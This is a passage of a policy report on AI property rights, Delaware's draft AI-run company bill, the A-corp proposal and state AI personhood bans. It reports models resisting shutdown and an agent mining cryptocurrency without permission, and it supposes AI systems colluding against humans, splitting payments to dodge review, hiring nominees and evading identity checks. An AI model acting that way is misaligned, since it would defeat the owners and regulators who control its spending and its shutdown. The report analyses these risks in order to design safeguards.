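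### AI systems that rob people and spare each other

AIs that own property could agree to respect only property held by AIs. They would then get human assets without putting their own at risk. Assadi takes this possibility seriously, along with a rule that protects only those best at coordinating.

Assadi doubts that AI systems could coordinate well enough to rely on either rule. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they hide their strengths or cannot commit to keeping their word. AI systems might show each other their code, but a neural network is hard to interpret, even for the system itself. They might build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement between them, but one side could hide a flaw in it. Assadi also asks why AI systems would unite against humans when mixed groups of both could just as easily compete with one another.

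The agents in the vending tests formed cartels but also broke them. AI systems would need to trust each other far more to seize the world's property than to fix the price of water.

History suggests that owners can protect their own property while denying that protection to others for a very long time. In the American South, slaveholders had secure property for generations while enslaved people could legally own almost nothing. The law and slaveholders' neighbours made it clear to everyone who was protected, so slaveholders did not need perfect coordination. A rule that protected only AI systems could be just as clear. It would be harder to enforce if many AI systems depended on human partners, so Assadi's argument is strongest while AI systems and humans still do business together.

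### Who would build an AI system that keeps its wages?

A company that spent a billion dollars training an AI would want the money back. If the AI could keep its earnings and work for someone else, the company might never build it. Windfall Trust suggests giving developers a share of what their AI systems earn. If copies of the system together earned $400 million a year and the developer received half, the developer would recover its billion dollars in five years, ignoring interest.

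Assadi sees the problem as an advantage because companies would have to train AI systems that wanted to repay them, which would give the companies a stronger commercial reason to solve misalignment. Salib and Goldstein instead take an AI's goals as given and ask only how the law could change its behaviour.

These two replies weaken each other. The AI's goodwill would matter less to the company if the law guaranteed the developer a share. If repayment depended on goodwill instead, the company would have to train the AI to be loyal to the company, and such an AI could still harm everyone else. Companies could also avoid the issue by building AI systems in countries that gave them no rights.

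Windfall Trust also argues that free AI systems would be more productive, because workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or invent things. It cites research finding that the end of serfdom in Russia raised national output by nearly 18%. The comparison may not hold, because developers can train an AI to work hard in a way that landlords could not train serfs. Windfall Trust concedes that forced labour often made its owners very rich while it held back everyone else. AI companies could therefore have good reasons to oppose these rights even if the economy would gain from them.

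A company owned by humans and run by AI systems, which some scholars call an A-corp, would avoid the problem because people would keep the profits. But then the AI systems would own nothing they could lose by attacking people.

### When would rights help?

The answer depends most on what an AI without property expects people to do to it. If it expects deletion and has some chance of escaping, the prospect of trade could give it a reason to wait rather than try to escape. If people can reliably switch it off, or it does not mind being replaced, property would mainly give it more resources. To find out which is true, developers could test whether a system resists replacement and whether an offer of payment makes it resist less.

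Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights as soon as AI systems could benefit from them, without waiting for certainty. They compare today's systems to children, who can usually cancel their contracts because they make foolish bargains. As an example, they cite a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They think that granting rights too early would do little harm, since weak systems would remain under human control. They expect that if an AI then did something terrifying, people would quickly unite to take the rights away.

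Property rights for AI systems could be hard to revoke if granting them turned out to be a mistake. By then, AI systems might own companies and employ thousands of people, who would lose their jobs if the rights disappeared. Making the rights easy to revoke would weaken the argument that they make people safer, because an AI has reason to keep the peace only if it believes that its property is safe. Starting with a small grant and expanding it only while people could still shut the system down would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also give the AI less to lose.

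## Can people own a company that an AI runs, and answer for what it does?

A government that does not want AI systems to own property could still let them run companies that people own. The owners would keep the profits and answer for at least some of the harm the company causes. Delaware's proposed artificial intelligence company (AIC) and a scholarly proposal called the A-corp would both work this way.

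### The rules for an AIC

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require an AIC to have exactly one member, who owns it, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes its own decisions in pursuit of set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The member could replace or retrain the agent. If the AIC had no agent, the member would have to run it and appoint a new agent within 30 days. If there were still no agent after that, a court could dissolve the company.

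The member can be a human or one of several kinds of Delaware business, including a corporation or an LLC. Section 81-201 bars one AIC from being the member of another, so two AICs could not own each other as Bayern's pair of LLCs would. But it does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. Covering indirect ownership would make the bar stronger.

The member must put in enough money at the start and keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 sets five conditions for this, and the AIC must meet all of them:

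1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the kind of business it does.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit.
5. Its cash, together with investments it can quickly turn into cash, is at least that minimum amount.

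Many legal claims depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, which is hard to prove for software. Under Section 81-103 of the draft, courts would presume that an AI agent and the AIC know any fact the agent can derive from its training. They would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent running a pest-control business ordered a banned chemical, the victims would not have to prove that it knew about the ban. For a large language model, the presumption could cover a great deal of published law and science. The presumption does not extend to the member, so it would help a victim collect from the company but not from its owner.

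Under section 81-301, the agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes, and the member can inspect it. The record would be useful to investigators if they compared it with the bank's records.

Under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), however, John Nay, who runs the legal AI firm Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, describe a company that can sue at the AI agent's direction. The draft's restriction would partly address Harari's fear of companies that sue people with no human behind them.

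### What happens when the owner dies or goes bankrupt

Bayern's memberless LLC is supposed to carry on after its founder leaves, but an AIC could not. Under section 81-401, a human stops being the member when she dies, goes bankrupt or has a guardian appointed for her by a court, and a company stops being the member when it dissolves or goes bankrupt. Under section 81-601, an AIC without a member dissolves at once, with no 90-day period in which to find another.

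Suppose a woman dies owning an AIC with assets of 3 million dollars and debts of 1.5 million. Her executor can wind up the company and pay the creditors. The draft provides that any remaining assets go "to the member", but by then there is no member. The natural reading is that the remaining 1.5 million goes to her estate and then to her heirs. If the member were a bankrupt firm, the money would presumably go to that firm's creditors. The AI agent would not keep any of the money in either case.

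However, under the draft an executor "may" wind up the AIC but doesn't have to, and Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, can appoint a receiver only for cause. The agent could still have access to the accounts in the meantime, because no rule requires anyone to switch it off on the day the company dissolves.

### Who pays a claim for 10 million dollars?

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $1 million. An AIC that runs delivery robots has $3 million in assets, including $1.2 million in cash, and $1.5 million in liabilities. It passes the asset test because its assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum, which total $2.5 million. One of its robots then badly injures a stranger, who wins $10 million in court. No court has interpreted the draft, so the analysis that follows is one reading of it.

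Under section 81-303, the debt is the AIC's alone, and the member does not owe it merely because it is the member. If the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the accident, the stranger also cannot make the member pay by arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or agent. That leaves the AIC's 3 million dollars to pay debts of 11.5 million. If all the creditors rank equally, each gets about 26 cents on the dollar, so the stranger collects about 2.6 million. The member pays nothing beyond what it has already invested.

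Sections 81-402 and 81-403 seem to imply the opposite. They require the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and they let the AIC's creditors enforce this duty on the company's behalf. After the judgment, the liabilities plus the minimum come to 12.5 million, so the member would have to add just over 9.5 million. The AIC could then pay the stranger in full. On this reading, limited liability protects the member very little while the AIC stays in business. The duty could begin before the trial, since the asset test counts contingent liabilities.

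A member would have good arguments against paying. Section 81-303 rules out liability "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a duty to cover every judgment would leave that section with little effect. The member could also dissolve the AIC straight after the accident and rely on section 81-604, which limits a member's liability for claims against a dissolved AIC to whatever the member received from it after dissolution. The stranger would answer that section 81-303 covers only liability that arises "solely" from being the member, and that the duty to add capital is a separate obligation. Either side could win, so if lawmakers want the duty to cover ordinary business losses but not large injury claims, they should write that into the bill.

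The stranger may do better with the second part of the capital test. A company whose robots can do $10 million of damage arguably never had sufficient capital if its assets exceeded its debts by only $1.5 million. Having the state's minimum would not settle the question, whereas carrying the legal minimum of insurance did for the taxi owner in *Walkovszky*. But undercapitalisation would not automatically make the member liable under section 81-303. The stranger would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's agent or instrument.

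Adequate capital does not protect a member who uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of the law, or who allows business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" to include violations that the member should have known about. If an AIC that delivers groceries began to buy political advertising, for example, a member who could have seen this in the records would be at risk. Members also remain liable for their own misconduct. The draft allows an AIC to buy liability insurance but does not require it, although insurance would help the stranger much more reliably than a legal argument about how these sections fit together.

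### A trial under state supervision

At first, AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt businesses from some rules. Under the draft, the trial would last 30 months, and each participant would have up to 24 months to test one business idea.

A committee with ten voting members would decide which firms could take part. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also sit on it. The governor and the Secretary of State would choose the other six members and could dismiss them. Two of the six would be lawyers and two would have experience of AI. Applicants would have to describe the risks that outsiders would face, prove they had enough capital and swear they could switch the agent off. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, which is a short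 time to judge how an AI agent will behave with real money.

Before doing business with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who was behind it, that they had limited liability, that the state did not endorse it, when the test would end and where to complain. The state could close an AIC much more easily than an ordinary company. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved if she had reasonable grounds to think that the participant was breaking the law, was about to do so, or was harming Delaware's residents. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which she chairs.

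The trial would be narrower than the general rules on AICs. Those rules allow a human to be a member, but only an "entity" can apply to take part in the trial, and the definition of an entity excludes individuals. The customers and suppliers with whom an AIC can test its business must also be entities. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell tutoring software to a school but not to a parent. That would keep consumers out of the trial but would not protect the pedestrian, who never agreed to deal with the robot's owner and received no disclosure.

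Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, sees a "big transparency question" in the plan. The draft gives some grounds for concern, because the records that participants submit would not be public. The timetable is also a problem. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment, and a trial that began at the latest permitted date, six months in, would end at about the same time. The final report would be due up to six months after that, so lawmakers might have to decide whether to extend the Act before reading it, without the full record that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the trial to give them.

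### Does Delaware need a new kind of company?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says and that a ban would probably fail. If no American state gives the agents a legal form, they say, the activity will move abroad and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach, whereas victims can at least sue a registered company. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the idea, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

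Most of the critics object to the liability shield. WHYY quotes Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, who sees no overall plan for dealing with the damage AI-run companies could do. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about firms outsourcing liability. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the shield to be too generous, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), state representative Frank Burns predicts that the shield will encourage firms to use riskier models.

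Whether Burns is right depends largely on whether the liability shield overrides the duty to add capital. If it does, the owner of the robot company keeps the profits and leaves most of a very large loss to the victim, so riskier models become more attractive. If the duty overrides the shield, the owner of an AIC takes on more risk than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and few firms would want an AIC.

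Hoffman's objection is harder to answer. A firm can already put an AI agent in charge of an ordinary business that it owns, as Andon Market's owners did. A Delaware LLC also has limited liability, and it needs no minimum capital, no log of its manager's actions and no warning to customers that software runs it. A reckless founder would therefore choose an LLC. This partly defends the AIC, which adds little to the ways firms can already avoid liability. But it also weakens the sponsors' case, because the AIC's rules bind only firms that volunteer for them, and those are likely to be the more careful ones, attracted by legal certainty or exemptions from licensing rules.

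James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the bill on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer feared that AICs would protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and he asked for the state's documents by 9 November. Meyer complained that the letter had come just before an election.

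Comer's letter also raised Norm Ai's role. According to Delaware Public Media, the company leads a partnership with the state to develop the rules for industry, and Delaware paid it $10,000 for consulting in September. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a Delaware lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted the bill. In WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*, his firm replies that practising lawyers have always helped write the state's company law. That is a fair description, but it also means that people who could profit from AICs have helped design them.

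Comer will probably not pursue the matter himself, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027, which would end his chairmanship (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Burns, a Democrat, thinks both parties are concerned about AI and warns that Congress could take company law away from the states altogether.

Delaware's lawmakers have yet to consider the bill. The governor signed a resolution asking the AI Commission to draft a sandbox law by January 2026, according to DeRobertis's *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*. The June draft has no sponsor or bill number, and the session the commission prepared it for ended on 1 July, as Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) reports. At the end of November, Fasken wrote that the bill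 was still waiting for the legislature to return in January. The bill will need a three-fifths majority in both houses because it would tax each AIC 1,000 dollars a year.

### Which AI did it?

Fining an AI-run company or suing its owner requires knowing which AI system caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and none of the other systems accepts responsibility.

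Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Thin identity is not enough because even a careful owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, and Arbel and colleagues want it to be able to treat AI agents similarly.

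Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If each twin is just as happy when the other succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other keeps the money, so a court would have to punish both. Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair. In Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, models that already resisted being switched off resisted more when they were told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about what happens to their copies.

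Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. A public register would list its human owners. The company could act only with a digital signature, which requires a secret key. An AI system with the master key could do anything the company could lawfully do, and it could give other AI systems "tokens" with narrower powers. If each of the 17 copies had a token that let it spend 100 dollars in total, together they could lose no more than 1,700 dollars. A bank would check each token against the register in a fraction of a second and refuse any payment above the limit.

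This is a good solution to the thin problem, provided that AI systems use it. The law would treat every signed action as the company's own, so the company could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions, and investigators could find the owner through the register. Owners would have limited liability by default, and Arbel and colleagues propose no fixed minimum capital. They do not expect voluntary use to be enough, since criminals prefer anonymity and people cannot choose which robot injures them in an accident. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps in public dealings and businesses to check their signatures.

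### Would AI systems protect the company's money?

The A-corp's answer to the thick problem relies on a prediction that the AI system with the master key would not share it with systems that had other aims. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal. The A-corp would own both, and the system could lose both if it shared the key. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of a model, one trying to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The first would be wise to let the second look up prices but not pay for tickets.

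If the first copy shared too much, each copy would spend the company's money on its own plan until none was left to pay for the computers they run on. Arbel and colleagues expect such companies to fail and those whose AI managers pursue consistent goals to survive. A fine would then take money that these managers need, giving them a reason to keep the company within the law, whether or not they cared about the law itself.

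But a consistent goal can be harmful. Competition removes companies that waste money, but a company that hides its fraud well will grow. Fines deter harm only if courts catch most of it or set the fines high enough to make up for what they miss.

The problem of the twins could also arise with companies. Suppose two A-corps have AI managers with the same goal. The first company has 100,000 dollars and does something illegal that earns the second 1 million. Even if a court takes everything the first company has, the managers have 900,000 dollars more to spend on their shared goal than before. A court might recover the rest if it could prove that the companies were connected. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding companies to discourage AI systems from creating large numbers of them. A 50-dollar filing fee would not do that, though a minimum capital requirement of 1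 million dollars probably would.

Today's AI systems are also worse at protecting money than the argument requires, since agents in the vending tests fell for frauds and pranks. Arbel and colleagues would reply that owners will learn which models to trust as badly run companies fail. Learning this way is acceptable if the company sells drinks, but a company that handles dangerous chemicals could hurt many people before it ran out of money.

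An AI system might also get resources without the company. Arbel and colleagues argue that an escaped copy of a model would be as inert as DNA in a test tube if no A-corp paid for its computers. That is true only if the copy cannot steal computing power or find a seller who doesn't check who is buying. Theft is a realistic possibility, since Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency without permission.

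Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that a human owner whose AI managers had different aims from hers might pay herself all of the company's assets and close it. An AI system that expected this would have less reason to build up the company's savings. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers spend some of the company's money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. This would give the managers more to lose by breaking the law. But the company would then be funding goals that the owner might not share or understand, which is much of what worries people about AI ownership.

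### Could the owner stop a harmful payment in time?

The owner of an AIC could read its records, replace the agent or dissolve the company, but all of these take time. The agent could spend money without approval, so the owner might learn about a payment only from the log. Even if the owner of the robot company checked the log every morning, the agent could spend all 1.2 million dollars of the company's cash overnight. If the bank enforced a limit of 20,000 dollars a day, spending it all would take 60 days, and the owner could step in after the first day.

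The draft does not require such a limit. Fasken says each AIC must have guardrails encoded into it before it starts work, but the June text requires only a summary of the agent's structure, abilities and training. If an owner insisted on approving every payment, the agent might not meet the draft's definition of an AI agent, which has to work without routine supervision. Requiring approval only for unusually large payments should be compatible with that definition.

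An owner who noticed a harmful payment might also struggle to cancel it. Under section 81-302, membership alone does not give the owner power to act for the AIC, so a bank could refuse the owner's instructions and wait for the agent's. The owner could avoid this by arranging authority over the account when it was opened. Switching off the agent would prevent further payments, but it would not recover cryptocurrency already sent or stop a contractor who had been paid and was already working.

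The A-corp's tokens are better in this respect because the bank checks the limit before any money moves. However, the AI system with the master key sets the others' limits, and the proposal does not require a limit on the master key itself. Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the owner hands over this key at the start. They do not explain how she could quickly take it back, though their footnote about closing the company assumes that she can. She would be safer if the public register also contained a limit that only she could change, so that a bank would refuse any payment above that limit without her signature.

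Human review is practical only if the owner has few decisions to check. Suppose a firm owns 50 companies and the AI manager of each makes 40 decisions a day. At one minute per decision, a person would need more than 33 hours to review one day's records. The firm would probably give the job to another AI system, which might share the managers' weaknesses, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's. If a person reviewed only the decisions that exceeded the spending limit, and these were 1% of the total, there would be 20 a day, few enough to check each one properly. An AI manager could still split a large payment into small ones to avoid review, so the limit would have to cover each company's daily total as well as single payments.

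## Which legal limits could keep AI-held property from being used against people?

A careful owner can limit what an AI manager spends, but the owners who most need such a limit are the least likely to set one, so lawmakers would have to impose limits on everyone. So far, American states have mostly passed laws that deny AI systems personhood. These laws are easy to pass, but they do little about money that belongs to a company or is controlled with a private key.

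### The state bans

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), "environmental elements", artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". AI was not the main target. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned other legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law took effect on 1 July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

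Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI became law on 21 March 2024 and took effect on 1 May. Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, weather, plants or astronomical objects. The definitions in the Utah Code (2026) include courts and the legislature as governmental entities, although a later legislature could repeal the ban. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to cover the rights of companies as well as those of humans, so a Utah court could not give an AI system the lesser status of a company either.

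Nobody is responsible for enforcing Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI. When opponents sued over the ban, the State of Utah (2025) argued that the governor and attorney general were the wrong defendants because the law "lacks an enforcement mechanism" that requires them to act. In practice, the ban matters only when someone asks a court or agency to treat an AI system as a person.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) also lists bans in North Dakota and Tennessee, but these two laws are definitions of the word "person". Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their 2023 bill before they passed it, leaving a general definition for use in reading statutes. Tennessee's law, which became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the word "person" in the state's code,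 according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). Its sponsors complained, among other things, that companies had appointed robots as chief executives (Tennessee House GOP, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

A definition of "person" that excludes AI, like Tennessee's, may affect company law more than Idaho's ban does. Company statutes commonly require a manager to be a "person", so an AI agent could not formally be a manager in a state with such a definition. But Bayern's LLC would probably still work, because its operating agreement makes the company's actions depend on the program's output without appointing the program to any position.

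Bills in other states are more specific. Ohio's House Bill 469 would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a Missouri Senate bill that would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers or directors. Neither bill was among the enacted bans that AI Frontiers listed on 1 September 2026.

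Oklahoma's House Bill 3546 would deny AI systems personhood in general terms. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, says that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies should not be able to blame it for a car crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action on the bill after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that Maynard hoped to bring back some of his ideas on AI in new versions. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel plans a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

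| State | Status | Expressly bars AI from owning property? | Expressly bars AI from managing a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | No | No |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | No | No |
| North Dakota | Passed in 2023, as a definition | No | No |
| Tennessee | Passed in April 2026, as a definition | No | No |
| Ohio | Bill, not law by September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Missouri | Bill, in committee in March 2026 | Yes | Yes |
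| Oklahoma | Bill, no action after April 2026 | No | No |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 | Not in the announced plan | Not in the announced plan |

A law that denies AI systems legal personhood stops them from owning property, even if it doesn't mention property, because only a legal person can hold title. The last column matters more, because an AI system that manages a company can control the company's property without holding title to it.

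### What a ban on personhood leaves open

AI Frontiers observes that the four laws do not address whether a non-person can run a corporation. Suppose an AI system runs an Idaho LLC with 10 million dollars. The LLC is the legal person and owns the money, so the AI system can direct all of it without being granted personhood itself. Idaho's law protects the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. Oklahoma's bill has a similar exemption, according to BillTrack50.

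Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI systems operate. The conflict seems slight for an ordinary LLC, since the legal person is the company rather than its software. A new form like Delaware's AIC would be a harder case in Idaho, because the exemption might not cover a form that did not exist in July 2022.

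A ban does nothing about a wallet either, since anyone or anything with the key can move the coins.

California law also offers a more direct remedy if firms try to blame their AI systems. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains. This rule applies whether or not AI systems are legal persons, but it does not help a victim who cannot find a defendant with enough money to pay damages.

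The idea behind the bans is popular. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. AI Frontiers objects that the bans are premature and would be hard to undo if personhood turned out to make AI systems easier to hold to account. But a legislature can repeal a ban with one vote, and property rights would be much harder to take back, so lawmakers who are unsure have a reason to start with the ban.

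### A human in control of every AI system

Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every system, that the systems be listed in a register, and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. If an AI agent paid for a campaign of harassment against a journalist, the police could look up the agent, find the person who controls it, and read why it made the payment, and that person could not claim that nobody was in charge.

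The easiest way around this rule is to hire a figurehead. In the 1990s, the Channel Island of Sark had fewer than 600 residents, who together held about 15,000 company directorships, mostly for people they had never met. An AI system could similarly pay someone to be its controller on paper. A legislature could limit how many systems one person may control and make that person liable for what those systems do, which would at least make figureheads more expensive to hire.

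Brensing (2026) argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that once AI systems pursue goals of their own, naming a responsible human becomes a formality because she no longer makes the decisions. This is a real danger, but a regulator could test for it by requiring her, in an unannounced drill, to stop a payment and shut the system down without the system's help. If she failed, the system would lose its registration.

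A model's written reasoning may not be its real reason for a decision, so requiring reasoning that a court can read would be less useful than it sounds. The bank's record of the model's payments would be better evidence.

A registration rule also depends on banks and other firms checking the register and refusing to deal with unlisted agents, because criminals will not register theirs.

### Disclosure of beneficial owners

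In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury. Brensing thinks that this law and similar European directives have partly addressed LoPucki's worries about algorithmic entities.

That is out of date for the United States. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country and kept the reporting duty only for foreign companies that register to do business there. A founder who forms an LLC in Arizona for an AI system to run therefore does not have to report. An Argentine company that an AI system runs might have to report if it registered to do business in Arizona.

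Even the original rule had a gap, since it required companies to report the individuals who owned or substantially controlled them. A memberless LLC run by a program might truthfully have reported that it had none. European rules require a company that cannot identify its beneficial owner to name its senior managers instead. Police can then question those managers, but another person or a program may be making the decisions.

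Disclosure would work much better if there were consequences for naming no human owner. A registry could refuse to form such a company, and could dissolve an existing company that loses its last human owner. It could then stop LoPucki's dyad, in which two LLCs own each other, as soon as someone filed an honest form for either company. A dishonest founder could still give a friend's name, so the registry would have to check that the friend exists and knows they have been named.

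### Identity checks by banks, exchanges and hosting firms

Banks are a better place for these checks because a company that wants dollars has to use one. American banks must identify a company customer's main owners and at least one human with significant responsibility for running it. The Treasury's 2025 exemption left this separate rule in place. An AI-run company with no humans could not open an account without giving false information.

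Cryptocurrency exchanges in most rich countries also have to identify their customers, so a program that controls a wallet will usually face an identity check when it sells coins for dollars. But it can avoid the check by trading directly with private buyers or paying suppliers in coins. Hosting firms often require little more than a working means of payment. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but an AI-run Delaware LLC would count as a domestic customer.

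An AI system using a false identity has to get past only one hosting firm's checks. If 20 firms each catch 90% of false identities and their mistakes are independent, a system that applied to all 20 would have about an 88% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Firms could reduce that chance by sharing the names of applicants they refuse, as banks in some countries do with suspected fraud.

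None of these measures would detect a human nominee, who has a real passport and an ordinary bank account. Banks would have to look for signs that someone else is giving the orders, such as hundreds of payments an hour from a customer who claims to run a small consultancy, but they would miss an AI system whose payments resembled a human's.

The law could also reward nominees for reporting the AI systems whose property they hold. American regulators pay people who report financial crimes up to 30% of the penalties. Suppose a nominee earned 100,000 dollars a year for holding 2 million dollars for an AI system. If the penalty were the full 2 million, she could receive 600,000 dollars for reporting the system, and it would be sensible for the legislature to grant her immunity too. An AI system that expected this would have trouble trusting any nominee with a large sum, though it might rely more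 on threats.

### Caps on what AI systems may hold

Crawford would cap the size and duration of purpose trusts, and a legislature could apply the same idea to anything an AI system owns or controls. A simple cap on size would be easy to avoid. If each system may hold 1 million dollars, a thousand copies can hold a billion. The cap would have to cover the combined holdings of all copies of one model, or of all systems that answer to one controller, and it would have to treat companies under common control the same way. This would be hard to enforce if the tax office cannot tell which model is running which company.

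A limit on the type of asset is more promising, since government bonds would be much less useful in an attack than a private server farm. A legislature could let AI systems hold bonds and bank deposits but bar them from owning data centres, weapons makers or controlling stakes in large companies. AI Frontiers suggests nearly the reverse, a narrow ban on access to bank accounts or the stock market. That would keep AI systems poorer, but without bank accounts they would have more reason to use cryptocurrency, which is harder for courts to reach.

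American law already generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and it usually bars them from owning more than 20% of a business, counting their insiders' holdings. A similar payout rule for AI systems that own property would slow the growth of their wealth, but the fastest-growing holdings would still gain share. In the earlier example, where AI-held wealth grows at 15% a year and other wealth at 3%, a 5% payout would delay the point at which AI systems own half of all wealth from year 63 to year 117. If AI-held wealth earned a more ordinary 7%, it would grow at about 1.7% a year after the payout, so its share would shrink.

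Limits on duration could work like the rule against perpetuities, but with a fixed number of years because AI systems do not die. The limits also need a rule about who gets the property when the term ends. Otherwise an AI system could transfer everything to a new trust or company the day before the deadline.

### Bars on political spending and computing power

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have property but would forbid them to buy political influence. In Canada or France, this would extend a rule that already applies to companies. In the United States, an AI-run company could challenge the ban with the free-speech arguments that the Supreme Court accepted in *Citizens United*. The ban would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied to AI systems that own money in their own name, rather than to companies they run. An AI system could evade any such ban by paying a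 nominee to donate. Humans still do this, although it is a crime.

A regulator could limit how much computing power an AI system may buy, based on the work it does. A system running a gift shop could rent enough for one shop but would need permission to rent enough for a thousand. A complete ban would make no sense, since an AI system needs servers to run. Brensing cites research that treats computing power as a point of control because governments can see who has it and decide who gets more. AI Frontiers suggests a related penalty, in which a judge cuts off an AI system that breaks the law.

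The seller would have to enforce the allowance. If an AI system bought a small allowance from each of ten providers, each would see only a small customer, so the providers would need a shared record of purchases. The system could also avoid renting servers by buying finished work from another company's AI model. An allowance would not have stopped Alibaba's ROME agent from mining cryptocurrency, because it used computers it was already running on.

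### Compulsory insurance

The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in the same 2017 resolution that raised the idea of electronic persons. Such insurance would remove the reason to put each delivery robot in its own company with almost no assets, because a firm would gain nothing by splitting up if every robot needed its own cover of 10 million dollars.

The premium also gives the firm a reason to be careful. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a 10 million dollar injury would cost at least 10,000 dollars a year to insure, and one ten times safer would cost about a tenth as much. An insurer facing such a large payout might demand spending limits and records that some owners would not adopt on their own. The minimum coverage has to be high enough to compensate victims, though, since the legal minimum did little for the man injured in *Walkovszky*.

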